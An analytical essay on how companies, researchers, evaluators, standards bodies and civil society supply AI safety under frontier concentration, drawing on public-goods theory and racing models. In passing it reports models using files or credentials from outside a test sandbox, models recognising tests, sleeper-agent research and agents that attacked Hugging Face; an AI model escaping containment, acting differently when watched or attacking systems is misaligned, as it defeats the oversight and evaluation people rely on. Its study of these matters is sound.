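# Who produces AI safety when a few companies hold the frontier? The role of companies, researchers, evaluators, standards bodies and civil society

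## What counts as producing AI safety, and who besides governments does it?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or behaviour nobody intended. Governments do part of this work, but much of it is done by non-state actors, meaning people and organisations outside government. These include the companies that build the systems, universities, non-profits, organisations that test models, committees that write technical standards, and the employees, campaigners and insurers who push the companies to take more care.

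Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The other actors often need something from these companies before they can do their own part, such as a model to test or a record of what went wrong. How much they need depends on what they are trying to produce, since "safety" can mean several quite different products.

### Five products, and what kind of good each one is

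Producing AI safety can mean producing any of five things: knowledge from research on how models work and fail; safeguards that a developer builds into or around a particular model; assurance, which is evidence outsiders find credible that a claim about a system's or a company's safety is true; shared rules and standards; and outside pressure that gives developers a reason to act.

Economists classify goods by whether the provider can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this scheme to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A private good, such as an oil reserve, has both properties. A common good, such as fish in the ocean, is open to all but can run out. A club good, such as a satellite network, can serve more users without running down, but its owner can still exclude people. A public good, such as a stable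 climate, benefits everyone, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because a company that provides it pays the full cost but captures only part of the benefit.

Blomquist and colleagues ask whether AI safety as a whole is a public good. Taken product by product, the answer is more mixed.

Research knowledge is a public good once somebody publishes it openly. One example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent is a model with a hidden bad behaviour that some trigger sets off, and a probe is a small program that looks for signs of it in the model's internal activity. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites the paper as an example of work on security flaws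 that enter through training data. Any laboratory can copy the method, and copying it takes nothing from Anthropic. By contrast, a method kept in an internal memo is available to only one company. Blomquist and colleagues class even academic journals as club goods, presumably because only subscribers can read them. Developers sometimes have a good reason not to publish because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety work also advances what models can do, so sharing it freely may spread dangerous capabilities.

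A safeguard is usually much closer to a private good. For example, a misuse classifier is a program that screens users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse, such as weapons work, and blocks what it flags. A company can keep its classifier to itself. Strictly speaking, the classifier is then a club good with a single member, because the code does not wear out with use. But running it takes computing power and staff time that the company cannot use elsewhere, and it is tuned to that company's own model. Ball's paper also cites *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which describes how to train such filters from a written set of rules. That method is public, but the working filter on a commercial model belongs to the company that runs it. If the filter stops someone from making a weapon, it also protects people who have never used the product.

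In assurance, an evaluator's time is a private good, because a week spent testing one model can't be spent on another. The type of good that the resulting report provides depends on who may read it. A confidential report that goes to the developer and a few large customers is a club good, and a report on an open website is a public good. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, publicly disclosed the conditions under which it had tested OpenAI's Astra model before release. Public results can still be weak evidence. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test setting.

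Shared rules are public goods when anyone can read and follow them. One example is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. A standard that only paying members could read would be a club good, as would a private channel where developers warned each other of new attacks.

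Outside pressure is close to a pure public good. If a public warning makes a company more careful, the people who kept quiet benefit as much as the person who spoke, but that person bears the burden alone. For example, anyone may act on the open statement in which Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models have become so good at recognising tests that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them. Insurance is different because the cover is a private good for the buyer, although the insurer's conditions may make the buyer's conduct safer for others.

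### The actors

Some actors contribute to AI safety in more than one way. Frontier developers do safety research and build safeguards, and some research non-profits also evaluate models. The table gives each actor's main contribution.

| Actor | What it makes | What it needs from a frontier developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Safeguards, research, internal tests, system cards (reports on a model's capabilities, risks and tests) | Its own management's budget and consent | Anthropic |
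| Academic and non-profit researchers | Research knowledge, open tools | Access to models, sometimes computing power | Redwood Research, which studies loss of control |
| Third-party evaluators | Assurance from outside the company | Early access to unreleased models, time, technical detail | METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) |
| Embedded evaluators | Assurance from inside the company | Access like an employee's to systems and staff | Accenture, at Anthropic |
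| Standards bodies | Shared rules and test methods | Experts' time, knowledge of internal practice | CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies |
| Industry associations | Common practice, exchange of information | Membership, money, candour | Frontier Model Forum |
| Employees | Warnings, internal and public pressure | Inside knowledge, freedom to speak | Dan Selsam, OpenAI |
| Watchdogs | Public comparison of promises with conduct | Published policies and system cards | The Midas Project |
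| Insurers | Prices for risk, conditions for cover | Data on incidents and losses | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |

Apart from the developers' own needs, those in the third column differ in how easily a company can refuse them. A watchdog can work from documents that are already public, but an evaluator cannot test a model before its release unless the developer agrees.

### How few companies train at the frontier

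Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, or compute, each of five of the top frontier developers had in use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI is a research organisation, and its estimates combine the compute used for research, training and serving customers. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, that would match the peak speed of the developer's actual mix of chips.

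| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide, and the order of the top two could easily be reversed. The scale is more certain. One million H100-equivalents would let a laboratory do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives from the same five companies and Nvidia signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

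OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google alone owned roughly a quarter. Anthropic and Google also rent capacity from SpaceX, the parent company of another AI developer, SpaceXAI.

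Capital spending gives a sense of the cost of joining this group. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026 as of October: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. Some of that money is not for AI, and much of the AI spending will serve cloud customers or rank advertisements. Still, the spending strains even these firms. A Reuters analysis in *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) found that the same four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects between January and September, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Belfield (2024) concluded in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the hundreds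 of billions of dollars he expected frontier training to require by 2030.

Large AI data centres are few as well. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within the margin of error. The underlying data cover only an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, so the list may omit a large site.

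### What else the same companies hold

Compute is the easiest of safety work's inputs to measure and probably the easiest to replace, since it is the only one that anyone with money or a grant can rent from a cloud provider.

Developers have access that outsiders lack, most clearly to unreleased models. A developer has a new model for weeks or months before the public does, and in that period only the developer and those it invites can look for dangerous capabilities. Developers also hold the training records, which show what data went in, what behaviour the company rewarded, and how the model changed between checkpoints (copies saved during training). Without these records, a researcher who finds a strange behaviour in a finished model will struggle to explain it. Incident data, meaning records of misuse and of systems acting against instructions, are kept in the logs of the company that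 runs the service, so outsiders learn only what the company or a victim reports.

Skilled staff can at least change employers, but the companies compete hard to hire them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Ball concludes from this position that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for any of the seven frontier safeguards he lists. These include checking training data for security flaws, hardening models against attack, watching for illicit requests and giving governments models to test before release. His conclusion seems right for monitoring requests, which nobody else can see. It is less obvious for another item on his list, research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend),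 because outsiders do it too.

### Where the claim of concentration weakens

Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The later medians in the table above add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the time. The share would be about half if new chips took six months to install instead of three. Epoch AI expects the share of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow.

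The count of five leaves out Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) starts with American companies largely because Epoch's researchers know them better. It names the leading Chinese laboratories as examples of developers competing globally with fewer resources. Belfield's older estimate that international rules for the frontier could focus on five to ten companies may therefore be safer.

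Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and some of these models, such as DeepSeek's, are not far behind the leaders in quality. Outside researchers can therefore examine a capable model without asking permission. But anyone who has the parameters can also remove the safeguards, frequently with very little compute, and the developer often cannot see how people use the copies. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he acknowledged that the next generation could change the answer.

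## Do fewer developers mean more safety or less?

Economic theory gives reasons to expect either more safety or less when there are fewer developers. A company with a large share of an industry bears a large share of the damage when the industry's product does harm, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. A few companies can also reach agreements more easily than many can, and outsiders can monitor them more easily. But each company has more control over what outsiders know, and fewer rivals can contradict it. The outcome depends a good deal on which kind of safety is at issue and how hard the companies are racing.

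### Why small groups supply more

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that a self-interested member of a group will pay the full cost of something that benefits the whole group if its own share of the benefit is worth more than that cost. The condition is F > C/V, where F is the member's fraction of the group's benefit, V is the size of that benefit and C is the cost. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member meets this condition. Members of small groups tend to have larger shares, so small groups are more often privileged.

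Suppose a safety project costs 10 and averts an expected harm of 100 (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The developers together would bear 30 of that harm, split equally among them, perhaps through lost customers and damaged reputations. People outside the industry would bear the other 70.

| Number of developers | Harm each one avoids | Cost of paying alone | Does one gain by paying alone? |
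|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | It breaks even |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | No |

Five developers could still fund the project by splitting the bill, since each would pay 2 to avoid a loss of 6. Olson called this an "intermediate" group. No member gains enough to act alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. Such a group may get what it wants, but only with some coordination. In a much larger group, which Olson called "latent", nobody notices a missing contribution, and members contribute only if they are separately rewarded for doing so or punished for not doing so.

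Unequal groups do better in Olson's theory. If one of the five developers bore half of the industry's harm, it would avoid 15 by spending 10, and the other four would benefit without spending anything. Frontier developers differ in size, though perhaps not by enough. If harm followed Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, OpenAI would bear about 28 per cent of the five companies' total, slightly less than the one third the example requires. Nothing shows that harm follows computing power, however. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea of a privileged group to states, which might set safety standards for their own advantage and also benefit everyone else.

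Concentration can't solve the whole problem. If the project costs 40 instead of 10, even a sole developer will refuse, because it would spend 40 to avoid 30 in harm to itself. Sharing the cost among several developers doesn't help, since their combined benefit is still 30. The project doesn't happen, even though society would gain 60 from it. Mergers only change how harm is divided within the industry, and the other 70 still falls on outsiders.

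Olson also expected small groups to spend too little when they do pay. A sole developer that bears 30 per cent of the harm will stop adding to its safety budget once an extra unit of spending averts less than about 3.3 units of harm. One of five equal developers, bearing 6 per cent, will stop at about 17. Society as a whole benefits from more spending until an extra unit averts only one unit of harm. The sole developer therefore comes much closer to the right amount but still falls well short.

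### Two developers who each hope the other will pay

With two developers, either would gain 5 (15 − 10) by paying alone. But each would rather the other paid, because it would then keep the full 15.

There are two stable outcomes in which one particular developer always pays, but nothing in the situation determines which one will occur. If neither can count on the other, a third outcome is possible, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer pays with probability p. Paying gives a developer 5 for certain, and waiting gives it 15 × p on average. Each is willing to leave its choice to chance only if these are equal, so p = 1/3. The probability that neither pays is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Both pay with probability 1/9, spending a total of 20 on a project that needed 10.

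A sole developer would have funded the project every time. Olson described this danger in a footnote, where members of a privileged group all hold back because they mistakenly believe someone else will pay. He thought it unlikely that they would keep making the mistake permanently. In the mixed equilibrium, however, nobody is mistaken, since each developer is responding correctly to the odds that another will pay. Olson's optimism is still reasonable where developers can see that nobody has acted and have time to try again, but less so where the harm might come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a similar point about larger groups, where a few members may gain enough to supply a good for everyone but then face a free-rider problem among themselves.

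### Whether the total, the worst or the best effort counts

In the example, one payment buys the whole project. The usual theory of public goods adds contributions together, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules are common. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, as much as the largest provides.

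Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the builders all work on one wall and its strength comes from their combined labour, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the worst effort. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best effort.

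Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to AI. They treat developing assessment standards as a combined effort and basic safety monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere can create risks for everyone. Their best-shot examples are breakthroughs in robustness and in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The same approach can also apply to the five safety products.

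| Safety product | Rule that seems to fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research knowledge | Best shot for breakthroughs, total for the slow build-up of results | Everyone can use one good method once somebody publishes it |
| Safeguards | Weakest link | Someone who wants help with a weapon can pick the model with the poorest filter |
| Assurance | Best shot for test methods, weakest link for testing itself | One untested model can do the damage |
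| Shared rules | Total effort to write them, weakest link to follow them | A single developer can ignore them or move somewhere with lighter ones |
| Outside pressure | Total | More customers or critics usually carry more weight |

Having more developers can then make it more likely that at least one lacks adequate safeguards, but also that at least one makes a useful safety discovery. Suppose that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of maintaining adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 59 per cent with five developers and 35 per cent with ten. For research, suppose that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding some badly needed technique. With five developers, the chance that at least one finds it is 41 per cent. This arithmetic assumes that a developer tries equally hard however many rivals it has, which Olson's argument gives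 a reason to doubt.

In Varian's model, each party chooses its effort in response to what the others do. If reliability depends on total effort or on the best single effort, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and the rest free ride. Adding identical parties leaves total effort unchanged, even though more effort would be worthwhile because more parties benefit. If reliability depends on the weakest link, no party gains by being more careful than the least careful one. When costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs, so reliability falls. When the parties are identical, their number makes no difference, and self-interest can lead them to the right level of effort.

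That last result is too optimistic for AI because everyone affected in Varian's model is also a contributor, so the model has no equivalent of the 70 units of harm that fall on outsiders. Varian also keeps each party's benefit fixed as others join, whereas in the worked example a developer's stake shrinks from 30 to 6.

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between the rules. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) had participants contribute in sequence. As theory predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. If companies behave similarly, they will be most tempted to wait for one another when the work depends on research breakthroughs.

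Having fewer developers seems to help most clearly with safeguards. But this benefit depends on how many developers have dangerous models. That group includes makers of open-weight models a little behind the leaders, so it may not be small even when only a few companies hold the frontier.

### The racing model

Safety work costs money, and in a race it also slows a developer down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

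Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

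When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. When μ is small, a less skilled team can easily win by being more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, and the result depends on what the teams know.

*No team knows any team's capability, including its own.* If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose s = 1 if that figure is above 1. Each extra team lowers everyone's precautions, unless skill matters so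 much that all the teams still choose complete safety.

*When each team knows only its own capability*, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risks. Adding teams makes each one less careful, but it also makes the winner less likely to be a weak, reckless team.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two teams. Extra teams tend to narrow this gap and so increase the risk.

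Putting numbers into the paper's formulas, with enmity at 0.5, gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In most of these cases, five teams are more dangerous than two. The exception is private knowledge at high μ, where the fall in the chance of a weak winner outweighs everything else. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number. They also find that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, although they note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. The information in the model concerns how capable the teams are,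 so this finding isn't an argument against publishing safety tests.

The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. It assumes that the race has a single finish and that only the winner's precautions matter. If several companies' systems remain in use side by side, the weakest-link rule may be a better description. The model also assumes that every increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who could punish a careless winner.

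Under these payoffs, a sole team would choose complete safety, since it would have no rivals to outrun and would lose the prize in a disaster. But in the worked example, a sole developer turned down a project that cost 40 and would have averted harm of 100. The results differ because the only downside of precautions in the racing model is lost speed. A monopoly therefore looks safer in the model than it probably would be in practice.

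Enmity can matter as much as numbers. When the teams know nothing, the risk depends on n and e only through their product, so two teams with enmity 1 are exactly as dangerous as five with enmity 0.4. A merger that left two bitter rivals might achieve little. It would also matter who merged. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next team. If two followers combined and caught up with the leader, the risk would rise even though there was one team fewer. (The model itself doesn't let merged teams become more capable.)

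### Races without a finish line

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, think that AI development may be a perpetual race, with companies trying to stay ahead and no final winner. Companies in such a race can still face pressure to cut spending on safety. A company that does so can expect to move up the ranking, so its rivals make cuts to keep up. They all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

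This argument holds only if being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research, and they know more about the market and the rules. If being late is only a small disadvantage, companies have less reason to hurry.

They also ask why the pharmaceutical industry, where reaching the market quickly is also valuable, hasn't raced to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. This suggests that the number of companies may matter less than the minimum standard they all have to meet.

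Where there is no such standard, the companies have to cooperate, which here means that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment while still competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats doesn't gain much.
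- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Having fewer companies probably makes trust easier, since each can monitor the others. It may not reduce the temptation to cheat, because in a close race between two companies, one could take the lead outright by taking a shortcut. Whether companies have cooperated in practice is a separate question.

Askell and colleagues add in footnotes that a leader far ahead of the second company has less incentive to trade safety for speed, but that a company able to keep out future competitors would probably face weaker, though not zero, market incentives to make its product safe. So a large lead may be good for safety even if a permanent one is bad for it. But a company can't easily have a large lead without trying to make it permanent, which seems to be a difficulty for anyone who hopes that a careful leader will solve the problem.

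### The case for a small number

The advice to merge comes from Armstrong and colleagues. Other writers support parts of the case for concentration without recommending it. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, which implies a manageable job for inspectors. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to come up with new safety practices. It recommends that regulators set broad principles and that regulators and third parties then watch closely how developers apply them. This would be much easier with five companies than with fifty. However, the paper also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information.

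Another argument favours keeping safety researchers near the most capable models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider an international project that would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models for safety work. They warn that it might not get enough access to models, and that drawing researchers away from frontier laboratories may not be worthwhile. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew first-hand the advantages of working inside a laboratory and also had a stake in them.

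### The case against

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build weapons but thinks centralising access is the wrong response. He objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a few private companies let them. His example is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski thinks the main problem was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

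He argues that safety itself comes from correcting errors. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants a well-funded research commons where people outside the companies can do the same for AI. The comparison is suggestive, but it supports having many people check the work more than it supports having many developers. Ten developers that all kept their results secret would correct few of one another's mistakes. A developer can test a rival's released products, but it normally can't see the rival's training records or unreleased models.

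*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) focuses on the control of information. Frontier companies know most about what their models can do, so the most concrete warnings tend to come from them. The companies may be sincere, but the rules they recommend could also hold back competitors, and outsiders have trouble telling concern for safety from self-interest. Policymakers then have to take advice from the companies they want to regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that existing outside evaluations don't remove this conflict of interest, because the companies still decide who gets access, what is in scope and how much becomes public. They also worry that a few companies could become single points of failure for everything built on their models.

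Neither piece calls for the unrestricted release of every model. Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions that can share knowledge responsibly without publishing everything, and they cite patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for disclosure. Even with nuclear weapons, they argue, enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge the government. Their proposal would add informed outsiders without necessarily adding developers, which seems to answer the objection about secrecy more directly than increasing the number of frontier developers would. The two pieces aren't entirely independent, since Asawa and Gonzalez thank Konwinski for his help. Academic researchers would also presumably benefit from the funding they ask for.

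Olson's theory strengthens the worry about political power. If small groups are better at pursuing their common interests, a handful of developers will be better at lobbying as well as at funding safety research. Olson also noticed that the same companies that want as few rivals as possible in the market welcome every ally when they lobby for lower taxes or a tariff. AI developers could similarly invite newcomers to share the cost of safety research while supporting rules that make it hard for those newcomers to compete.

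### Safety work that also improves the product

The theory has assumed that a developer pays for safety and gets only a share of the benefit from the harm it averts. But some safety work also makes the model better, which Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability. They think some work, such as content monitoring, incident procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms, can be separated fairly clearly from capability research. Alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check) are much harder to separate.

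A developer has more reason to pay for safety work that also improves its own product. Each of the five developers avoids 6 units of harm if the project goes ahead, so none will spend 10 on it. If the project also makes the payer's own product worth 5 more, any one of them would gain 11 by paying 10. Competing developers should therefore be fairly willing to fund reliability, which customers notice, but less willing to fund incident procedures, since customers mostly don't notice those.

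But the payer now has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and if it does, the knowledge is no longer a public good. The work may also speed up the race. It doesn't fit the racing model, in which more safety always means a lower score, and a developer that improves both at once may be hard to distinguish from one that only claims to. Blomquist and colleagues use "safety-washing" to mean presenting advances in capability as advances in safety. They suggest that trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure might let developers share safety methods without revealing sensitive technical details.

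### Does calling safety a public good let developers off?

Blomquist and colleagues raise this objection to their own framework. People often say that AI safety is the responsibility of the leading developers and states, which gives those actors a clear duty to act. That duty may look weaker if safety is treated as a public good that everyone needs and should help provide. Companies may also invest less in advances if they have to pay for them and share them. Blomquist and colleagues see a parallel in climate policy, where countries may hesitate to pay for emissions cuts that benefit everyone.

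The objection is stronger for some safety products than for others. Many funders could reasonably pay for general research into how models fail, because nobody in particular caused the ignorance it removes. But without safeguards on a company's own model, its product harms other people, and Askell and colleagues compare such cases to pollution. The fact that clean air is a public good doesn't mean the people who breathe it should pay for a factory's filters.

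The result in the worked example depends heavily on how much of the harm developers bear. The example assumed that under current conditions they bear only 30 of the 100 units. If the law or something else made them bear all 100, each of five developers would avoid 20 by paying 10, so any of them would gain by funding the cheaper project alone. A sole developer would also fund the project that costs 40, and so would either of two developers, since each would avoid 50. Three or more developers would still have to share the cost of that project.

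## What safety do the frontier companies supply, and what do they keep to themselves?

Frontier developers supply a good deal of safety, even though they would bear only part of any harm their products caused. They share some of it with the public through research papers, system cards, incident reports and safety frameworks, which are policies that match safeguards to capabilities. Each company keeps control of the safeguards themselves, including how strict they are and who is exempt from them.

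In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is for general use, and its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos is mainly for vetted organisations. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Users will notice that change, but few of them could check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

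Anthropic also reported test results that an outsider would have struggled to produce. It ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The improvement is large, but the new models also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of it may only reflect that they are better at recognising tests. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

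Companies also have some freedom over when they publish. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, on 10 August 2026. The announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), gives the model's rating under the company's safety framework (High, one step below Critical) but says the system card will follow at "a later date". In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the successor and linked to its system card. OpenAI also published an incident report in August, a technical account of how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

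### How much safety research do they publish?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. The figures below credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

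| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cited the companies' papers far more. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind also wrote more papers than any of them.

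The companies wrote mostly about alignment and about testing models, usually before release, while research on bias came largely from universities. To find work on harm in everyday use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found 67 company papers and 217 university papers. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. Only six company papers examined how models influence people's behaviour, and nobody in either group had studied addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

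Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But the gap between 4 and 6 per cent is small, and universities have no product to protect, so commercial incentives can't explain all of it. The keyword search will also have missed papers that used other words. The study leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. It also lacks the papers on Meta's website and an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so it probably understates the companies' influence. Citations also measure attention, and a much-cited paper may not have made any product safer.

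An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted 61 papers on safe AI development by approach. IAPS warned that three approaches might progress slowly without outside money or effort: building deliberately flawed models to study, safety among several interacting AI systems, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Counts like this are rough. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in the branch of interpretability he knew well. Strauss and colleagues took some of their company papers from the same dataset, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

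### What stays inside

Companies leave some of their research unpublished. Strauss and colleagues see signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Its shift from pure research towards building the Gemini models probably also contributed.

Records of how people use the models, and of what goes wrong, are even harder to get. Anthropic has a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting privacy, but in 2025 it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not business customers who reach the model through their own software. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR got access to Anthropic's systems much like an employee's, but it still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic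 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Strauss and colleagues think this secrecy is economically rational. Detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour, and a company that publishes them gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would give them a stronger reason to prevent it, but also to hide the data that would help others prevent it. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for companies that share such data, modelled on the protection American banks get when they report suspicious transactions.

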